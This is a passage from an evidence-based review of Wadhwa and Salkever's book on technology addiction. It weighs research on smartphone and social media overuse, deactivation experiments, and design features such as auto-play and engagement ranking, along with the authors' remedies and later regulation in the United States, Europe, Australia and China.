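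In the extract, Wadhwa and Salkever admit that there is "no defined category for technology addiction" and that the American psychiatric manual, the DSM, had left out internet addiction. They then wrongly say that the manual puts online gaming in its section on gambling addiction. The DSM lists internet gaming disorder among conditions that need further study. The World Health Organization's current classification, ICD-11, in force since 2022, does recognise gaming disorder. To be diagnosed, a patient must have lost control over gaming, put it ahead of other activities and carried on despite harm, normally for at least a year. Neither manual contains a diagnosis of addiction to smartphones, social media or e-mail.

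Mark Griffiths, who studies gambling at Nottingham Trent University, told Digital Trends that smartphone addiction exists but is rare. He said most heavy users have a habit rather than an addiction, and that excessive use is often a symptom of another problem in the person's life. David Ellis, one of the researchers behind the 23-person study, is more critical of the idea. In *Technology Addiction Claptrap* (2019), he suspects that family doctors would name social deprivation as their patients' biggest problem, well ahead of technology. He is probably right, but smaller problems can still be worth fixing.

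His criticism of the measurements is more damaging. Lancaster University's *Why fears over smartphone “addiction” are based on flawed evidence* reports his argument, made with Brittany Davidson, that most studies measure phone use with surveys, that people's answers match recorded use poorly, and that governments should not base policy on such surveys alone. But random errors in people's guesses would normally make a real link between phone use and unhappiness look weaker than it is. The link would look too strong if unhappy people overestimated their use more than happy people did.

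In their essay for Porchlight Books, Wadhwa and Salkever wrote that an unhealthy relationship with technology is "not usually equivalent to alcoholism or drug addiction". This description is milder than the one in the preface and has better support.

### Do people use these products more than they want to?

The best evidence comes from an experiment that the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song published as *Digital Addiction* (2022). They recruited about 2,000 American Android users and recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Participants who were offered money to cut down for three weeks reduced their use by 39 percent, and they were still using the apps less after the payments ended. This suggests their use was habitual, since they were no longer being paid to limit it.

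Other participants got a tool for setting daily time limits on their own future use, with no payment for using it. They cut their use by 16 percent, or 22 minutes a day, over 12 weeks, although a person with perfect self-control would not need such a tool. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song used the results in a model of how people form habits and misjudge their future behaviour, and estimated that self-control problems caused 31 percent of social media use.

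That figure depends on the model's assumptions, and the participants were volunteers during the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, when many people had little else to do. The results for the limits don't depend on the model, and are strong evidence that people overuse these apps by their own standards. But if self-control problems account for just under a third of use, most of the time people spend on the apps is time they want to spend there. This fits the book's argument about conscious choice much better than its language of addiction.

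How often people check their phones may be a better measure of lost control than how many hours they spend on them. A team led by Andree Hartanto at Singapore Management University followed 181 iPhone users for a week, Deseret News (2025) reported. On days when people checked their phones more often, they had more mental slips, such as losing a train of thought or leaving a task unfinished. Total screen time was not related to these slips, and time spent on navigation and some social apps was associated with slightly fewer of them. The study was observational, so people might check their phones more because they are already distracted that day. Still, it gives some support to the book's complaint about notifications, though less to its complaint about time.

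### Does using them less make people happier?

Wadhwa and Salkever write in chapter 1 that quitting social media is linked to "marked increases in well-being". Later experiments have found increases, but mostly small ones.

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The main comparison covered about 1,700 people. Those who left gained an hour a day, and spent some of it with friends and family and some watching television alone. Their well-being, measured by questions about happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety, rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone in the exact middle of the population past about 4 people in every 100. They also knew less about the news, but were less politically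 polarised. The gain in well-being was far smaller than a simple comparison of heavy and light users would have suggested, so in this case the correlations exaggerated the harm.

A much larger experiment followed before the 2020 presidential election, with almost 20,000 Facebook users and more than 15,000 Instagram users. Allcott and colleagues reported its effects on users' emotions in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025). People who stayed off Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, compared with people who stayed off for only the first week. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.041 standard deviations. The Facebook effect seemed to come mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25, but these findings were exploratory.

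Both experiments took place just before American elections, when a feed may be unusually unpleasant. Participants knew they had quit, and some may have felt better because they expected to. The experiments could also miss part of the harm, because each person left while their friends stayed, and so escaped the app but lost touch with what everyone else was doing. The experiments didn't measure how a whole school or town would feel if everyone used Instagram less.

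Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues found much larger effects in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health, and subjective well-being* (2025). They asked 467 people to install an app that blocked the internet on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and go online on a computer. One group started immediately and the other two weeks later, so the two could be compared. Mental health and well-being improved by roughly half a standard deviation, and people did better on a test of sustained attention.

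This result is the most favourable to the book, but it also needs the most caution. Only about a quarter of participants kept the block on for at least 10 of the 14 days. The participants had volunteered for a study about using their phones less. Castelo and colleagues compared the improvement in depression favourably with the average effect of antidepressants, but drug trials use a placebo to subtract whatever patients gain from expecting to get better, and this study had no equivalent.

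They attributed part of the benefit to what people did instead, such as exercising, going outdoors and meeting others. *The Social Price of Constant Connectivity* (Kushlev, 2019) had already suggested that phones distract people from the company they are in and remove small encounters, such as asking a stranger for directions. In an interview with Georgetown University, Kushlev says that gaming might even be good for a player, but that five hours of it leave less time for sleep, exercise and friends. If phones do harm by displacing other activities, reading a good novel could do some of the same harm, and the content of the feed matters less than *Your Happiness Was Hacked* implies.

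The psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski make the best case against alarm. Large surveys contain dozens of questions about technology and dozens about mood, so a researcher can combine them in thousands of defensible ways and get almost any answer. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), they ran the plausible combinations on data from more than 350,000 teenagers in Britain and the United States. Technology use accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the differences in well-being. Eating potatoes had nearly as negative an association with well-being as technology use did, and wearing glasses had a more negative one.

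Newer data on young people support the same conclusion. A University of Manchester team led by Qiqi Cheng followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 for three school years and published its results in January 2026. Pupils who reported more social media use or gaming did not have more symptoms of anxiety or depression a year later.

Twenge and others reply that combining boys with girls, or television with Instagram, hides the harm to girls on social media. An average effect close to zero is also compatible with serious harm to a few people and small benefits to many others. But Wadhwa and Salkever wrote that all of society had a harmful addiction, and harm that widespread should be easier to find.

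### Is design the cause?

Deactivation removes friends, news and advertisements along with every design technique, so it can't show which of them caused the harm. To identify the cause, researchers must change one feature and leave the rest alone.

Schaffner and colleagues tested the book's own example, Netflix's auto-play, in *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors* (2025). Among 76 American Netflix users, those who switched auto-play off watched less per day and in shorter sessions. So the default does change behaviour, as Wadhwa and Salkever suspected. But participants were split on whether auto-play did more harm than good, and the fact that people watched less doesn't show that they were happier.

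The closest test for engagement-based ranking is *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), an audit of Twitter by Milli, Carroll and colleagues. In early 2023 they collected the posts that the ranking system had chosen for about 800 users, along with the newest posts from the accounts each user followed, and asked the users about both. Sixty-two percent of the political posts the system chose expressed anger, compared with 52 percent of the newest political posts. The ranked political posts were also more hostile toward the other side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about their opponents.

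Users did not prefer the political posts the system picked for them. Across all subjects, though, they slightly preferred its choices to the newest posts, which weakens the claim that ranking simply works against the user. Milli and colleagues also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see. That reduced the anger and hostility, but it may also have given people more posts that agreed with their existing views.

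The audit measured reactions to individual posts at a single time, so it doesn't show that months of ranked feeds make anyone less happy. Facebook's experiment with a feed closer to date order shows that ranking affects how long people stay, but it doesn't show whether ranking affects how they feel. To test whether design affects happiness, someone would have to change the ranking or auto-play for a large random group and follow their mood for months. The companies are in the best position to run this study, since they already run similar experiments to measure engagement.

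## The remedies for users, companies and governments

Wadhwa and Salkever recommend disconnecting selectively, with each person deciding what to use and when, rather than giving up phones altogether. In their essay for Porchlight Books, they note that people recovering from drug addiction are often advised to move to another neighbourhood, away from old friends and other triggers, but nobody can move away from technology. An employer would quickly reject an applicant who refused to use e-mail, some schools set their tests on tablets, and a teenager whose driver has been drinking needs a phone to get a lift home.

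Wadhwa and Salkever think the effect of a technology depends on the context in which you use it. When Wadhwa first visited China, he needed a hotel concierge to write down his destination for taxi drivers. By 2016 he could find his way with a phone and hold slow conversations through a translation app, which left him freer to enjoy the trip. They think a map app has the opposite effect in your home town, where you watch the blue dot and remember less of the journey.

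### Six questions and a sheet of paper

To decide what to keep, readers write the name of a product or habit at the top of a sheet of paper and draw a line down the middle. They list the benefits on the left and the drawbacks on the right. Then they settle a specific question, such as whether to take Facebook off the phone, ban screens from the bedroom or turn off the internet after 8 p.m. Wadhwa and Salkever suggest six questions to ask about each product:

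1. Does it make me happier or sadder?
2. Do I need it for my life or my work?
3. Does it distort my sense of time and place in an unhealthy way?
4. Does it change how I behave?
5. Does my use of it hurt people around me?
6. Would I really miss it if I stopped?

Wadhwa and Salkever based their list of questions loosely on proposed criteria for internet addiction, but it produces no score or diagnosis. A yes to the fourth question can even be good, because people buy fitness trackers to change their behavior.

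Salkever's own example is Spotify. He played music while he exercised and liked a feature that matched songs to his running pace, but he noticed that he spent about three minutes of a 30-minute workout, or 10 percent, managing songs. He still thought Spotify was good for him overall, and he used it to introduce his children to Bach and John Coltrane. The problem was how he used it during workouts, and choosing a playlist beforehand would recover most of the three minutes. The 10 percent may overstate the loss, since people lifting weights have to rest between sets anyway.

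The exercise works only if people know what they do with their phones. In the study by Andrews and colleagues, participants estimated less than half the actual number of times they picked up their phones, so someone working from memory could easily leave out their worst habit. The law professor Gaia Bernstein objects more broadly that people who try to limit their own use repeatedly fail, according to the description of her book in Seton Hall University's *An Interview with Gaia Bernstein, author of the celebrated book UNWIRED*. She wants governments to regulate instead. That is too pessimistic about self-help, because the voluntary time limits in the *Digital Addiction* experiment cut use by 16 percent, although a reduction of that size still leaves a lot for others to fix.

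Wadhwa and Salkever also advise readers to turn off most alerts, read e-mail in batches and phone friends instead of messaging them all day. The advice about alerts has some experimental support. In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (2019), Nicholas Fitz, Kostadin Kushlev and colleagues randomly assigned 237 people to different notification schedules for two weeks. Those who got their notifications in three daily batches felt more attentive and were in a better mood than those who got them as usual. Those who got none were more anxious and more afraid of missing out. These results support selective disconnection, at least for notifications.

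### What companies could change

*How design can make tech products less addictive* (LinkedIn, 2018), an extract from the book, sets out Wadhwa and Salkever's main proposals for companies. The most ambitious is a "user agent", a central account that stores one person's rules and applies them to every device and application. For example, a user might allow only family to interrupt after 9 p.m. A shopping app sending an offer at 10 p.m. would have to check with the agent, which would hold the message until morning.

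A phone's operating system could do much of this already, because alerts pass through it. It has much less control over what happens inside an app, such as whether the next video starts, so the full version would need the cooperation of companies that profit from interrupting people. Wadhwa and Salkever also say the agent would have to be habit-forming, using the industry's techniques for better ends. This fits awkwardly with their standard of conscious choice, because people would be ignoring the phone out of habit, even if most would be glad to have that habit.

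Their proposal for auto-play is simpler. Netflix and YouTube would leave it off until the viewer switched it on, and any company that kept it on by default would show a "Stop Auto-Play" button whenever it was running. In chapter 1, Wadhwa and Salkever say that a Play Next Episode button works almost as well as auto-play, and also that far fewer people would keep watching if they had to decide. Both claims can be true only if "works" means that the button is convenient. If the button kept people watching for just as long, turning auto-play off by default would achieve little.

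Wadhwa and Salkever also want products to offer help when someone's behaviour suggests problem use. The signs would include very long sessions, heavy spending and regular binge-watching. Slack might tell people that they send more messages than almost anyone else, and an e-mail service might offer batched delivery to those who reply fastest. On LinkedIn, they add that companies should preferably do this without identifying individuals, which is possible if the counts are made and stored only on the user's phone. Choosing the threshold is harder, because there will always be a top 5 percent of message senders, even in an office where nobody has a problem, and some of them will be managers whose jobs require many messages.

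Wadhwa and Salkever also want people to be able to pay money for services instead of giving up their attention. They imagine a Facebook bill that looks like a mobile-phone bill, with separate charges for removing advertisements and for a "Focus" button that blocks all notifications. Wadhwa told Rajghatta, in *We did not agree to sell our souls to Facebook and Google*, that he would pay both companies a small monthly fee to stop spying on him. But a company that charges to remove distractions has a reason to keep the free version distracting, and people who can't afford the fee would be left with that version.

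A bigger problem for this idea is that, as Wadhwa and Salkever concede, subscription services are "just as guilty" of grabbing attention as free ones. They hope that companies such as Netflix will hold back because, past some point, more viewing makes customers less satisfied, and they suspect these companies know where that point is. But Netflix had subscribers and no advertising when it introduced Post-Play, so charging customers doesn't remove the motive to keep them watching.

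Wadhwa and Salkever's last proposal relies on reputation. B Corps are companies, such as the clothing company Patagonia, that meet certain social and environmental standards. A technology company that wanted the label would have to let customers cancel in no more than three clicks, without an e-mail or a phone call, and warn people who averaged more than about two hours of use a day over a week.

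The cancellation rule is good because anybody can check whether a company follows it. Wadhwa and Salkever say California had just made "precisely this" compulsory, though the state's law was weaker. It required companies to let people who had signed up online cancel online, but it set no maximum number of clicks and allowed cancellation by e-mail.

The two-hour warning is cruder. MarketWatch's *Workplace technology is as addictive as a casino’s slot machine*, another of Wadhwa's articles, puts average Slack use in 2016 at 140 minutes per working day, or 11 hours and 40 minutes over five days. The average user would avoid a warning set at 14 hours a week only because of the weekend, while someone who carefully chose a long film to watch every evening would get one. Certification is also voluntary, and the companies that most need these rules have the least reason to apply.

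### E-mail and meetings at work

Wadhwa's proposals for employers address the kind of pressure that nearly killed him, which Johri thought the book blamed on technology. In *Could company “productivity policies” that regulate your email and meetings make you happier*, published on LinkedIn, he proposes that every company write a productivity policy. The company's mail server would deliver messages once every hour or half-hour. Its calendar would warn employees who spent more than 20 percent of their time in meetings, and the system would flag weekend messages, overuse of "reply all" and threads that went back and forth more than five times. He also likes Amazon's "silent start", in which everyone spends the first part of a meeting reading the agenda and background papers.

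Delivering e-mail in batches is a clever answer to the slot-machine problem. If the server sends mail only on the hour, checking at 10.20 cannot bring anything new. A researcher told The Workback that people have no reason to check when they know no e-mail will arrive, and that stress fell significantly in research that cut off people's e-mail.

The evidence on handling e-mail in batches is mixed. In *Checking email less frequently reduces stress* (2015), Kushlev and Elizabeth Dunn asked 124 adults to check e-mail only three times a day for one week and as often as they liked for another. They felt less stressed in the restricted week. But Gloria Mark, whose research on how often workers check e-mail is cited in the book, and her colleagues followed 40 office workers for 12 working days and found no evidence that those who handled e-mail in batches were less stressed. Mark's workers chose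 their own habits, so Kushlev and Dunn's experiment is better evidence about cause, although its participants knew which week was supposed to be better.

IMI, an Irish business school, reports an experiment in which companies raised employee satisfaction by almost 50 percent by setting aside one or two days a week without meetings. None of the companies went back to its old schedule.

Wadhwa's proposed "work-satisfaction index" could easily backfire. Companies would use their existing staff-monitoring tools to calculate a single number for each employee's fulfilment and the manager's compliance with the policy. Employees who know the company is scoring their contentment may feel more watched, and a manager can raise the number without improving anyone's job.

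Employers can also ignore their own policies when a deadline approaches. France has given employees a right to disconnect since January 2017, but *Sorting out the Truth About the Right to Disconnect in France*, by Pélicier Loevenbruck and Daubin, explains that the law doesn't ban e-mail in the evening or at weekends. Larger employers have to negotiate the rules with their staff. This is closer to Wadhwa's productivity policy than to the ban that many foreign reports described.

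### What the companies did

By the summer of 2018, Apple, Google and Facebook had announced tools to help people monitor or limit their use. In the India Currents interview *Facebook is comparable to drug dealers*, Wadhwa called them "PR maneuvers" and said the companies were only responding to public pressure. Still, several later products look a lot like what he and Salkever had asked for.

| Proposal | Closest later version | What is missing |
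|---|---|---|
| User agent | Apple's Focus settings (2021) | Little control over what happens inside apps |
| Focus mode with a grey screen | Google's Digital Wellbeing (2018) | Users have to set it up |
| Opt-in auto-play | YouTube, for users aged 13 to 17 (2021) | Adults still have to opt out |
| Paid Facebook without advertisements | Meta's European subscription (2023) | The feed is still ranked |

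Wadhwa and Salkever thought Facebook would probably never charge its users, but Meta later introduced the subscription listed in the last row, under pressure from European privacy law.

Changing the screen to grey can help. In a 2020 study by Alex Holte and Richard Ferraro, college students who did so used their phones about 38 minutes less a day. Time reminders can be almost useless if people can dismiss them easily. In 2023 TikTok gave teenagers a default limit of 60 minutes a day, which they could get past by entering a code. The tool cut average use in tests from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents that NPR reported in 2024. Participants in the *Digital Addiction* experiment cut their use by much more, but they were adults who had set their own limits.

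Defaults have stronger effects. In Chapter 1, Wadhwa and Salkever complained that Apple had hidden the control for advertising identifiers three layers deep in a menu. In 2021 Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps, and most users refused. They had presumably disliked tracking before, but few had looked for the setting. Similarly, the viewers in Schaffner's Netflix experiment watched less once auto-play was off.

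Facebook's feed change of January 2018 turned out less well. The company said it would show more posts from friends and family. Wadhwa and Salkever wondered whether these would include shared news articles, and Salkever did not want to see some of his relatives' political posts. Facebook did accept some loss of engagement. Mark Zuckerberg told investors that changes such as showing fewer viral videos had cut use by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly two minutes for each daily user.

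But the new ranking formula rewarded reactions and conversation. According to internal documents reported by the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021, a like counted for one point, a reshare for five and a substantial comment for 30. A post that drew ten long, furious comments therefore scored as much as one with 300 likes. Facebook's researchers warned that the change was rewarding outrage. Salkever's worry about his relatives was well founded, and the episode shows that replacing one measure of engagement with another doesn't guarantee that people get what they want.

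### How far the book goes on law

In Chapter 1, Wadhwa and Salkever repeat Harris's call for a digital bill of rights, with design standards that would force widely used products to let people go straight to what they came for. Facebook, for example, would have to let users open an event page without going through the newsfeed first. Wadhwa and Salkever say they are "in sympathy" with Harris's manifesto, but nearly all of their proposals for companies are voluntary, describing what responsible companies would choose to do.

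According to Silverstein's review, Wadhwa and Salkever want governments to work alongside companies, employers and users. A summary published in December 2018 says they urge people to take legal measures to protect themselves. Neither source names a specific law.

Wadhwa is more definite when he writes or speaks alone. He told India Currents that stricter regulation was inevitable, and asked whether Apple and Google should have to stop people from using their phones while driving. Apple had offered an optional feature for this since 2017. A compulsory one might have protected the cyclists on Highway 1, but phones have trouble distinguishing drivers from passengers. In March 2018 Wadhwa argued in an article that Facebook must be regulated because of its possible role in genocide, and that July he wrote that the company should be forced to shut down WhatsApp and fix it. Both demands are much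 tougher than anything he and Salkever propose for auto-play.

The phrase "digital bill of rights" caught on. Krishna's *Are Digital Bills of Rights A Sound Solution to Conflict* (2023) describes such bills as an increasingly popular response to disputes among technology companies, consumers and governments. But the laws that have come closest to Harris's idea regulate particular features and mostly protect children.

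### Laws and lawsuits in the United States

California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, passed in 2024, restricts what it calls addictive feeds, which select or order posts using information about the user. Companies need a parent's consent to show children these feeds or to send them notifications overnight or during school hours. The act also sets a default limit of one hour a day on these feeds, which a parent can change. New York passed a similar law the same year.

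NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, argued that California's law violated the companies' freedom of speech. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let most of the law stand for the time being. The judges held that whether a personalised feed counts as a company's own speech depends on how the feed works, so NetChoice could not defeat the rule for all its members at once. However, they blocked a requirement to hide like counts from children by default because it regulated the content of speech. Legislatures may therefore find it easier to restrict how feeds rank posts than to restrict the display of likes, although the book criticises both.

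Another California law, passed in 2025, makes Wadhwa and Salkever's usage warning a legal requirement. From January 2027, social media platforms must show minors a health warning after three hours of use in a day and again after every further hour. The warning must stay on screen for at least 30 seconds, which makes it harder to ignore than TikTok's reminder, but nobody yet knows whether it will make teenagers stop.

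People can sue over design features that no legislature has regulated. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their products had addicted her as a child, and awarded her $6 million. Both companies said they would appeal. The sum is trivial for either of them, but thousands of similar claims were pending. The verdict does not establish how often these products injure other people, and the experiments on well-being suggest that the average effect is small.

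### Europe, Australia and the charge of paternalism

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to people's mental and physical well-being. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the act through infinite scroll, auto-play, notifications and personalised recommendations. It considered TikTok's time-management tools too easy to dismiss, which is consistent with the company's own figures. The Commission suggested changes to the app's basic design, including adding effective breaks and phasing out infinite scroll.

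Olson (2026) reported in April that the European Commission was drafting another law, the Digital Fairness Act, which would switch off infinite scroll and similar features unless users turned them on. It would also cover notifications that exploit variable rewards. In 2018, Wadhwa and Salkever wanted companies to make very similar changes, which the Act would make compulsory.

Australia went further for children. Since 10 December 2025, platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to prevent anyone under 16 from holding an account, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty. The government said platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first weeks, but that figure doesn't show how many children got around the age limit, or whether those who stayed off the platforms felt better.

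China's experience is a reason for caution about legal limits. In 2019 the government restricted under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) examined about seven billion hours of playtime in China and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming declined afterwards. Their data did not separate children from adults, so they could have missed a change among children alone.

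Measures like these can be criticized as paternalistic, and Wadhwa and Salkever expected that criticism even for auto-play. They answer that a pause lets viewers decide for themselves. This is a good answer because auto-play has to be on or off by default, and at present the company chooses which. If it were off, a viewer who likes it could turn it on once and leave it on.

The same answer doesn't work for an age limit, which takes the decision away from the child and often from the parents too. Supporters have to argue that children need more protection than adults, or that a child can leave Instagram more easily when all their friends leave at once. The answer also doesn't fully cover the two-hour warning, which interrupts people who have already made up their minds. Letting adults turn the warning off would meet most of that objection but make the warning easier to ignore.
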